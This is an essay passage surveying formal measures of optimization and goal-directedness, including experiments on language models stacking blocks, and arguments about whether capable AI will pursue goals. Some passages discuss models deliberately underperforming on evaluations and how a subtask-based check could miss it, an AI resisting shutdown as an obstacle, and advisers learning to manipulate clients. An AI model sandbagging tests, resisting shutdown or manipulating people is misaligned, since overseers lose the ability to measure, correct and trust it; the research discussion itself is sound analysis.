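One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, such as 1, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce an error. If someone overwrites the guess with another number while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference. A team of builders in a sealed chamber, with food, materials and a blueprint, is also part of an optimizing system. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put up another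 the next day. By contrast, if someone moves one of the balls rolling around a billiard table, the balls will probably come to rest in a different arrangement. If someone nudges a satellite, it stays in its new orbit.

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak case, because a barrier can stop it. If the valley also contains a capable robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot will lift the ball over the barrier, so the system can recover from more kinds of disturbance. But the system is also fragile in a new way, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could disable the robot.

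Flint's approach helps with two cases that Daniel Filan had raised against definitions like Yudkowsky's. The first is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a small region, though nobody thinks of the cap as an optimizer. Flint answers that a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The second is a man's liver, without which he could not earn money. Flint agrees that the man and the economy around him form an optimizing system, but he thinks it is a mistake to ask which organ does the optimizing, just as it would be to ask whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. A tree that grows back from a stump also has no separate part that does the optimizing.

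Yudkowsky's measure starts from a result that has already occurred, whereas Flint's definition also depends on things that may never happen. Suppose nobody disturbs the builders and they finish the house. Under Flint's definition, whether they were part of an optimizing system depends on whether they would have replaced a wall if someone had removed it. A crew following a rigid script that didn't allow for repairs might have built the same house, and a film of the work could look identical. The basin of attraction also depends on what would happen from starting points that may never occur, because any one run starts from only one of the configurations in it.

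An optimizing system therefore has a disposition, as a fragile glass does. But this disposition is narrower than the capacity to achieve many goals, since it concerns a single set of targets. Flint's concept of retargetability is closer to a general capacity. It is the ease with which a very small change to a system would give it a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball somewhere else, but no such change would redirect a ball rolling downhill by itself. Making a tree grow leaves of another shape would require altering the genetic code in all its cells.

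Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, objects that Flint's definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds without being told in advance which one it is in. She also argues that if concern about AI were just concern about optimizing systems, it would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies. *Defining optimization*, a web page by researchers who treat the definition as one of their core problems, more readily counts simple cases like the ball in the valley as optimizers and reserves the word "agents" for the more interesting ones. It acknowledges that there is still no accepted formal definition.

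### Attempts at a better number

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects optimization with compression. An encoding gives each possible state of a system a code, and some codes are shorter than others. Wentworth defines optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular encoding. If better states have shorter codes, this is equivalent to maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by probability.

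Suppose three states have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Wentworth's method gives each state a probability in proportion to a fixed number raised to the power of the state's utility. If that number is 2, the proportions are 1, 2 and 4, and the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The ideal code lengths are then about 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits, so moving from the worst state to the best saves 2 bits. MacDermott and his co-author point out that the size of this saving means little, because utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying them all by ten would leave every choice the same but turn the 2 bits into 20.

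Yudkowsky's measure avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of outcomes, but this also means it doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. *Optimisation Measures*, which MacDermott and his co-author published later in 2023, gives an example in which three outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely by default. An action that makes the middle outcome certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action with an even chance of the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of only 2, but its average score is 0.79 bits.

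MacDermott and his co-author therefore listed the properties a good measure of optimization should have. It should vary smoothly with the probabilities and utilities, and multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each should not change it. It should be zero when an action leaves expected utility unchanged, and an action with a higher expected utility should get a higher score. If a lottery decides between two actions, the score should be the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities. They also wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird", which meant, among other things, that it should provide information that expected utility does not.

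They proved that any measure with all the formal properties is just expected utility, with zero set at the baseline and some choice of unit. That choice might depend on the baseline and the utilities in some subtle and useful way, so they regard the result as moderately strong evidence, rather than proof, that no measure can satisfy the whole list. They also consider that expected utility may have been the right measure all along.

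MacDermott and his co-author describe a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that gives up the property about lotteries. It defines the amount of optimization as the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would give an expected result at least as good. One way to measure the disturbance is by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This handles the AI and the coin rather well, because the score keeps rising as the AI makes its result more secure, whereas Yudkowsky's stays at about 1 bit. If the AI reduces the chance of heads from one half to one in a hundred, it scores about 2.3 bits, and at one in a million it scores about 9. The score still doesn't depend on what happens to the star.

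A commenter on the same post questioned whether a measure of optimization should follow expected utility. Suppose someone wants as much income as possible and could earn more from a menial job than from a successful armed robbery. Under the proposed conditions, taking the job counts as more optimization, even though the robbery may be much harder to carry out. A reply suggested that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit. The disagreement is partly about capacity, because carrying out the robbery shows an ability that the job might never require.

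Kosoy's variant ranks policies instead of outcomes. It asks, in effect, how rare a policy is that would do at least as well, if simple policies count as more common than complicated ones. In one version, a policy has "goal-directed intelligence" of at least g bits if there are a goal and a set of beliefs about the environment for which every policy that would do at least as well satisfies:

Complexity of the policy ≥ complexity of the goal + cost of the beliefs + g

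The complexities are roughly description lengths in bits, and the number of bits counted for the beliefs depends on how far they depart from a standard starting point. This prevents an observer from inventing a goal to fit whatever a system does. A goal of behaving exactly as the policy does will be about as complicated as the policy, which leaves almost nothing for g. The village idiot's password should add little to his g either, because the beliefs that make it useful have to include it and so need more bits.

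Kosoy's score depends on how a policy would do in environments it may never meet, so a policy has a score even if no one ever runs it. In this respect, the score is more like Legg and Hutter's formula than Yudkowsky's. It measures a capacity, although it is still calculated from how improbably good the policy is.

### Natural selection

Effect and capacity may differ most in natural selection, the process by which traits that help organisms leave more offspring become common. A stretch of DNA a hundred letters long has 4^100 possible sequences. If only one of them worked, finding it would count as 200 bits of optimization, and genomes are far longer. Yet the process involves no planning. Altair, in a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, describes it as generating random mutations, some of which die.

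Yudkowsky calls evolution a case of design with zero intelligence because it is inefficient. It finds out what works only by trying variations on actual organisms, over millions of experiments. He cites the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that an hour of a graduate student's work can achieve what a billion years of evolution could not. He does not mean that evolution is narrow, since selection can act on anything that affects reproduction, by whatever chain of causes, and it produced both the bee and the beaver. What a process produces may have abilities that the process lacks, just as Deep Blue could beat the programmers who built it at chess.

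Natural selection has another weakness under definitions of intelligence as a capacity to reach many goals. It favours whatever leaves more descendants, and nobody can give it another goal. Breeders get other results, such as sheep with finer wool, by choosing which animals reproduce, but the goal is then the breeder's.

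## The view that capacity and its use need separate measures

Natural selection achieves a great deal with very little ability, and an able system can achieve little if it uses its abilities poorly. Suppose two students get 60 per cent in an exam. One revised for weeks and could not have done better, while the other could have got 90 per cent but left halfway through. Their teacher needs to know which is which, because more lessons would help only the first. Anyone predicting their next results also needs to know, because a prize for the best mark might greatly improve the second student's result but hardly affect the first's.

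A result depends both on what someone can do and on how much of that ability they use, so two people with different abilities can get the same mark. Separating ability from its use takes at least one more measurement. Researchers who look for goals in the behaviour of machines face the same problem. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent that keeps failing may be unable to reach the goal or may not be pursuing it.

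### Use as a share of capacity

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They measure it with a ratio:

Goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-use return − random return)

A policy's return is its expected reward on a task. The random return is the return of a policy that chooses every action at random, and the full-use return is the highest return that any policy with the model's relevant capabilities could get.

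One task in their experiment is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable instrument. If there are four blocks, with heights spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm, two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model measures so badly that its best efforts would average 16 cm, and it gets 16 cm. Its ratio is (16 − 15)/(16 − 15), or 1. A second model could average 16.8 cm if it measured carefully, but it also gets 16 cm. Its ratio is (16 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.56, which means it has used only a little over half of its potential advantage over chance.

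A ratio of 1 therefore means that a model makes full use of its capabilities, however poor the result. A ratio of 0 means that it does no better than chance, and a negative ratio means that it does worse. The chess engine that works out the best move and then plays the worst can have a negative ratio. If a random mover would win 50 games in 100 against some weak opponent, and the engine could win all 100 but loses every one, its ratio is (0 − 50)/(100 − 50), or −1. A model can't do better than its capabilities allow, so a ratio above 1 means that the evaluator has underestimated them.

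The ratio is undefined if a model using its full capabilities would do no better than chance. For example, against an opponent who always resigns before the first move, the numerator and denominator are both zero. If the denominator is small but not zero, a slight error in estimating it can change the ratio a great deal. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that the best evidence comes from tasks that models can solve only by using their full capabilities.

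### Stacking blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested the models in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, which the models acted on by typing commands. Each measurement of a block had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for a block of 8 cm. For a block of that height, averaging four measurements would reduce the error to about 0.4 cm, and averaging sixteen would reduce it to about 0.2 cm. The researchers told the models that measurements were noisy and could be repeated without limit.

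Besides building the tallest two-block tower, the models had three other main tasks. In the first, they knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. In the second, they also had to build the towers, while the program replaced 20 per cent of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The third combined everything, so the models had to measure the blocks, choose an arrangement and build it.

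To estimate the full-use return, Everitt and colleagues tested the component skills separately and simulated a model that applied them fully. For the two-block tower, they first asked each model only to measure a block, and recorded its errors. The simulation added errors drawn from this record to the true heights, picked the two blocks with the largest resulting heights, and calculated the true height of their tower. They averaged 10,000 simulations for each setting. For the other tasks, they also tested how many arrangements a model could generate, how accurately it evaluated them, whether it picked the best one, and whether it could build a specified arrangement.

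In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their capacity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on the two tasks that involved measuring were small enough to be due to chance.

Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built a poor arrangement without doing so. Taking fewer measurements is not always a mistake. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, took three more measurements of the two that looked tallest, and built the best possible tower. But measuring less did hurt results,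 since most models that did so did not arrange the blocks optimally.

The results also show that the ratio differs from performance. No model did the second equal-tower task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high ratios on it because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on the full task, so their ratios were lower.

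The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower, except for the Gemini models. Everitt and colleagues infer that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. If the ratio itself were stable, an evaluator could predict a model's return on a new task from its ratio and its capabilities. A stable order doesn't establish that the ratio is stable, and all the tasks involved blocks. Everitt and colleagues say a proper test would need hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

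They also varied the instructions given to Gemini 2.0 Flash on the two-block task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. This supports the view that the model had ability it was not using, since encouragement contains no information about how to measure blocks. Even with encouragement, its return remained far below the estimate for full use of its ability.

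A forum post about the study, *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind), instead emphasizes how high the scores were, with the two best models above 95 per cent of full use and GPT-4 above 70 per cent. Such scores leave little room for improvement, so the tasks would have to be harder to show whether newer models make fuller use of their abilities. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those they tried often invented the environment's replies.

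### What the ratio takes for granted

The estimate of full use assumes that models use their capacity more fully on short subtasks than on long tasks. Everitt and colleagues argue that if this were false, either the models would have appeared fully goal-directed or the length of the larger tasks would explain the shortfall. Length is a plausible explanation because language models often do worse with more text. To test it, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse in some settings.

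This is good evidence that short tasks bring out more of a model's ability, but they may not bring out all of it. A model that can measure a height as often as it likes can estimate it very accurately by averaging many measurements. In one run of the measuring subtask, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three measurements and gave their average, which was wrong by 0.2 cm. The calculation treats such errors as limits on the model's ability, though the model could have reduced them by measuring more. Everitt and colleagues also use the number of measurements in this subtask as an alternative measure of goal-directedness. If stopping early shows a lack of goal-directedness, the resulting errors are a poor measure of ability.

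A model that holds back on the subtasks as well as the main task will get too high a ratio. Suppose a model builds four-block towers that average 16.2 cm. If its subtask results imply that it could reach 16.5 cm, its ratio is 0.8. If it could really reach 17 cm, the correct ratio is 0.6. *GDM paper* suggests treating an unexpectedly low ratio as a warning that a model is deliberately underperforming on tests, but this warning would fail if the model underperformed equally on the subtasks.

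The ratio could also be too low because a model may have every skill it needs but not see how to combine them, and its poor planning would then look like lack of drive. Everitt and colleagues read the records of the runs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. However, all the tasks with two equal towers needed a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best.

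A model can also have a low ratio because it is strongly pursuing some other goal. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, and either aim conflicts with measuring a block sixteen times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to how people and animals balance a task against saving energy. They argue that it is still worth knowing how far a model pursues the goal it has been given. That is reasonable for predicting how well the model will do the task, but less so for concluding that it has little drive in general. A fixed preference for short answers would also put the models in a similar order on all four tasks, so the stable order does not rule out this explanation.

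Experiments on other agents suggest that competing goals are a real problem. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate simple mazes. When it needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, agents received one goal and then worked on another for a time. The longer they worked on the second goal, the further the goals they later stated departed from the original, and most of the changed goals combined the two. A ratio calculated for the original goal would then fall, even if the agent was working as hard as before.

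### Goal-directedness as predictability

An earlier measure does not require estimating capabilities. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including Everitt, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. By this measure, a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it is pursuing a goal predicts its choices better than chance.

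They compare the system with a range of model policies that pursue the goal with different degrees of competence. For a single choice, a model policy picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If β is zero, it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. For a given expected utility, these are the most random policies that achieve it, so they assume as little as possible about the system beyond its goal. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is:

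MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of Σ [log(probability the model policy gives to the action taken) − log(1/number of possible actions)]

The sum covers all the system's decisions, and the average covers the situations and actions that its own policy produces.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that has cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model policy does the same, and the average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is −0.50. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, whose logarithm is −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always went towards the cheese, the prediction would be perfect and the MEG would be 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The maximum rises with the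 number of decisions, because a longer task can provide more evidence of a goal.

Everitt and colleagues object that measures of this kind do not separate a system's goal-directedness from its capabilities. Suppose a mouse with a cold always goes where the smell of cheese seems to come from, but is right only 80 per cent of the time. Another mouse always knows where the cheese is but goes there only 80 per cent of the time. Both have a MEG of 0.19. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, the ratio is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1 for the mouse with a cold and (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 for the other.

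An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows the same effect. They had policies for crossing a windy grid beside a cliff choose random moves between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. MEG fell towards zero as the share of random moves rose. It would have fallen in the same way whether the random moves represented clumsiness or indifference.

MEG is better understood as a measure of the evidence that behaviour provides for a goal than as a measure of performance. A competent agent usually provides more of this evidence, but the objection goes too far when it describes such measures as equating goal-directedness with performance. In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal region easier to reach by giving it more squares. The best policies for the easier tasks had lower scores for the stated goal, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is aiming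 at it. MEG also gives a high score to a policy that reliably produces the worst result, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that such policies could be given a negative sign. Without that sign, the chess engine that always plays the worst move may score as highly as one that plays to win, whereas its ratio is −1.

MEG can also allow for some limits on ability if the observer describes the situation differently. If the description records the smell that reaches the mouse with a cold, as well as where the cheese is, the mouse always makes the best choice given what it smells, and its score rises to 0.69. This works when an agent receives limited information, but not when it has the information and can't work out what to do with it.

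Arghal and colleagues looked for such limits inside the model. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's position and the goal's location from the maze-solving model's internal activity. The resulting maps were approximate, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. If a model moves towards the wrong square because its internal map puts the goal there, the failure is one of ability. But a probe can find information that the model does not use, so a match between map and moves suggests, but does not prove, that one caused the other.

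Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also criticise MEG for not separating being directed at a goal from being able to reach it. They imagine a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so seeking the black hole looks the same as wandering at random. They think the ratio might, in theory, handle this case. But a mouse using its abilities fully would reach the black hole no more often than one moving at random, so the fraction is again zero divided by zero.

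Rajcic and Søgaard's wider objection is that both measures depend on how someone states the goal, and small differences in the statement can change the result. A tennis player who wins narrowly may have done everything needed to win the match but much less than she could have to win by a wide margin. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, since a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a strong reason not to treat either number as a measure of drive in general, but an evaluator who gives a model a precise task can still ask how much of its ability it used on that task.

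### Tendencies that can be too strong

For block-stacking, using more of one's ability is always better. Other tendencies, such as risk-taking, help only in moderation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. Someone too cautious will take the $10, and someone reckless will try for the $500, even if both can calculate the averages.

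Exam designers often describe the effect of ability with a one-sided logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a determines how steep the curve is. If a is 1, someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance never falls as ability increases, and it reaches 88 per cent for someone two units above the difficulty and 98 per cent for someone four units above.

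For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

P(success) = A × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band in which success is likely. The first curve lowers the chance of success when the tendency is too weak, and the second lowers it when the tendency is too strong. The factor A makes the chance of success 1 in the middle of the band. The formula also uses steeper curves for narrow bands, so that the chance at each limit stays close to 50 per cent. In the example of the three bets, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With an initial steepness of 1, the chance of success is 100 per cent at −1, about 54 per cent at 1 and 4 per cent at 3. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve has no effect and the formula becomes the one for ability, so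 mathematically an ability is a tendency that can't be too strong.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models: GPT-4o, o1 and ten from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and versions of other models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1). They wrote multiple-choice questions on four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). The questions were easy so that wrong answers would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. The researchers then prompted each model to show the tendency at one of seven levels, from −3 to +3, and estimated the level that best explained its answers.

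For most combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the requested level and the estimated one was at least 0.9. Some models did not follow the requested level closely, and Nemotron's correlation for introversion was only 0.12. When no level was requested, Llama 3.2 had an estimated score of −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale. The high correlations show that the scale responds when a model follows instructions to behave differently, but not that a model's usual tendency stays the same across situations.

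Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether information about propensities helps predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text did not answer, so a model had to recognise when to say so. They trained classifiers to predict success from ratings of each question on 18 kinds of ability, then added a rating for ultracrepidarianism. A classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the average scores for models prompted to be diffident, neutral or overconfident.

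| Prompted tendency | Ability ratings only | With ultracrepidarianism added |
|---|---|---|
| Diffident (−2) | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Neutral (0) | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| Overconfident (+2) | 0.670 | 0.689 |

They repeated the comparison on six existing sets of questions, including law school and civil service exams, that were not designed to test a propensity. When the classifiers had already seen other questions from the same sets, adding ratings for three propensities raised the score by only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). When the classifiers had never seen any questions from a set, the gain was 0.019 (p = 0.0068), and predictions improved for ten of the twelve models.

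The gains are small, but they are in predicting how a model will do on something new, which is usually what evaluators want to know. However, the classifiers used ratings of the questions, not the models' own estimated propensities. The results therefore give more direct support to the claim that questions differ in the tendencies they call for than to the claim that measuring a model's propensity on one test predicts its behaviour on another.

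In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026), Romero, Li and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, the need for power, altruism and conformity. The European Union's code of practice for AI also asks developers to consider propensities. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 multiple-choice questions, each meant to be answered correctly by systems within a certain range of levels of a propensity. GPT-5.1 then judged each question's range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2 per cent. Romero and colleagues say that this tests only the consistency of the materials, and they do not estimate any system's propensities.

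Every intended range in the battery extends to one end of the scale. A single question can therefore detect either too much of a tendency or too little, but not both, and evaluators need both kinds of question to place a system between the extremes. The battery has no scale for how much of its ability a system uses. The closest scale is perhaps need for achievement, which Romero and colleagues define as a tendency to seek a standard of excellence in one's own performance. A system could score highly on that scale and still use little of its ability on a task set by someone else.

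## Does high capability bring the pursuit of goals with it?

Anyone who measures ability and its use separately assumes that a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. Some writers accept the distinction in principle but expect very capable systems to pursue goals as well. They argue that a machine able to run a company or design a new kind of power plant would have to behave as if it were trying to bring about particular outcomes, because no other kind of system could do such work. Their opponents think engineers can get the same work from systems that pursue only the task in front of them, or no goal at all.

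### Long tasks and unforeseen obstacles

Nate Soares of MIRI gave the best-known version of the argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). People had noticed that large language models didn't seem to want much, and asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the time were also poor at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects, and that this was more or less the same fact as their not seeming to want much.

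Long tasks are hard, Soares argues, because the world is large, nobody can observe all of it, and plans keep going wrong. To reach a distant target reliably, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way round it and then turn back towards the same target, rather than give up or pursue something else. He says that a system "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A system that is good at long tasks therefore wants things in this sense.

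The definition covers only behaviour, so it doesn't imply that the system feels anything. In an example Soares borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to describe it as having a goal. Flint's optimizing systems behave in much the same way, returning to their targets after a disturbance.

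Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system might pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it to pursue. Early humans might have looked to an outside observer as if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible, but they actually wanted things like good meals and admiring friends. The difference became clear when people invented birth control. If an AI system's targets differ from its developers' in the same way, Soares expects it to treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

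Soares describes the link between long tasks and wanting as almost tautological, and under his definition of wanting it nearly is. The conclusion about shutdown needs more than the definition. Soares counts a chess engine as a mild case of wanting, because it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent moves. Yet if the opponent tips the board over, the engine does nothing, because it responds only to obstacles within the game. The dispute is over whether systems that are good at long tasks in the world will have a similar limit on what they treat as an obstacle.

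Critics of the argument point out that a system may answer "Which action would get the most X?" well and answer it just as well for Y, so the person asking chooses the target with each question. One reply is that such a system can't give a long plan in a single answer. If a biologist plans to run ten experiments, each with three possible results that affect what she should do next, a complete plan would need 3^10, or 59,049, branches. Whatever does the planning therefore has to stay involved as the results come in.

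But the biologist can ask the question again after every experiment. If she asks ten times, the model only answers ten questions, but she and the model together keep returning to one target. By Soares's definition, the pair wants the result. Whether anyone should worry about the model depends on where the target is kept and who can change it, which the definition doesn't specify.

A later review of Soares's post calls its main point correct but not new. The review observes that people worried about AI are reassured when a model doesn't work hard at long-term goals on its own initiative, but people who want to sell an AI that can found companies see this as a defect, and fixing it would remove the reassurance. The review also suggests how a system that does pursue long-term goals might still be safe. It might have a stronger desire to act with integrity that overrides its other desires when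 they conflict. Its desires might be designed so that turning against its overseers would not seem good to it in new situations. Or people might choose not to build systems that carry out long projects alone.

There is some evidence for the first step, that adaptability and success at long tasks go together. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple tests for qualities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability, which the researchers expected a system to need before it could work alone for long. One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and three others had correlations above 0.8. The researchers call these results preliminary. The results also concern only tasks that someone has assigned, and a model could adapt well to those without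 having any other goal.

### Tools that would do better as agents

In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern bases an argument on competition between systems, using Holden Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. Both kinds of system work out which action would most improve some quantity, such as the length of a journey. A tool then displays the answer for a person to use or ignore, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent carries out the action.

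Gwern's case is partly economic. If a person's checks take half the time of every decision a trading program makes, even an infinitely fast program could only double the speed of the whole process. The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people played with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

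The other part is about intelligence itself. Gwern argues that a system learns and infers better if it can choose what to do at every level: which part of an image to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from, how to design its own successor, and what to try in the outside world. Choosing examples, for instance, can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a program has to find an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, and can check whether any number is above or below it. If it picks numbers at random, it needs on the order of a thousand to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. If it always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, it needs ten, because each answer halves the range and 2^10 is 1,024.

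Gwern uses the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of a system that chooses actions in an environment. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game had contained and improve from professional to superhuman strength.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing but communicate, which makes it a tool. So it can match any tool where action is useless and may do better where action helps. He adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and looks far enough ahead for its exploration to pay off.

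These conditions matter in practice, since Gwern concedes that systems with more choices to make are harder to build and can take far more computation to train. The proof also doesn't establish how much better the agent will be. A company might accept a small loss of performance for a system that is easier to control, but would be unlikely to accept a large one.

A bigger gap in the argument is that Gwern uses "action" very broadly. In his sense, a network acts when it decides which part of a picture to examine, and it could do this millions of times without steering anything outside itself. AlphaGo's moves in self-play affected only the game. So his examples are much stronger evidence that making choices improves capability than that capability requires pursuing goals in the world. Choosing which web pages to read or which experiments to run comes closer to pursuing such goals.

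In a remark added to the essay, Gwern says the danger of tools planning like agents seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. GPT-3 complicates both sides' arguments. It acquired a wide range of abilities from a fixed collection of text it had no part in choosing, roughly as a tool would. But those abilities included acting like an agent, and a suitable prompt was enough to make it do so.

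### Services with limits

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler objects to the picture of advanced AI as a mind with goals. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, including one that develops new services. Such a collection could eventually perform any task at a superhuman level. It could also supply agents, but progress wouldn't depend on them.

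LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task with limits on its output, resources and time. Superhuman translation would require detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science, but it would still be a service, and its task would end once the translation was done. Drexler's proposal therefore allows AI systems to be highly capable but limits what they use that capability for.

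Long projects are harder to fit into this scheme than translation. Drexler argues that high-level design work breaks up into distinct subtasks, none of which requires an agent. For a power plant, one system might propose designs, a second simulate them and a third look for faults, while engineers choose which designs to develop. He also argues that humans need not slow research down, because they can guide and monitor it from outside its central loop. For example, the engineers could review last week's designs while the systems work on this week's.

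Drexler considers whether a system that gives advice would learn to manipulate the people it advises. He thinks it might if developers optimized it for results alone, because persuading clients is one way to get results. But developers could instead optimize it for the results clients get when they follow its advice. A route planner scored on how long each route takes when somebody drives it gets no higher score by making the fast route look attractive. Drexler warns that AI services could still help people build dangerous agents, and that competition may favour appealing messages even if developers optimize this way. He also says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services need more study.

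More than four years after Drexler's report, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* still agreed with much of it but found that it had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given its critic the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Foundation models remove one reason to expect narrow systems, since a single model now has the abilities for thousands of services. But this doesn't show that the model must pursue any goal across those services.

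In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further and propose a system without goals. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. One component would generate theories that might account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect the theories' uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues want people to use it for research and to check the proposals of AI agents. They treat intelligence, affordances and goals as separate ingredients of agency, so they think a designer can increase intelligence while withholding the other two.

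Someone who agrees with Gwern will ask how such a system could become a great scientist if it never picks its own experiments. It could estimate how much each possible experiment would reveal and leave the choice to people, but then it has the same disadvantage as any other tool. Someone could also turn it into the core of an agent by repeatedly asking what would advance a goal and carrying out the answers. Bengio's proposal would then have kept capability and pursuit apart inside the machine, but only the operator's restraint would keep them apart outside it. (Whether a pure predictor counts as intelligent at all depends on how one scores it.)

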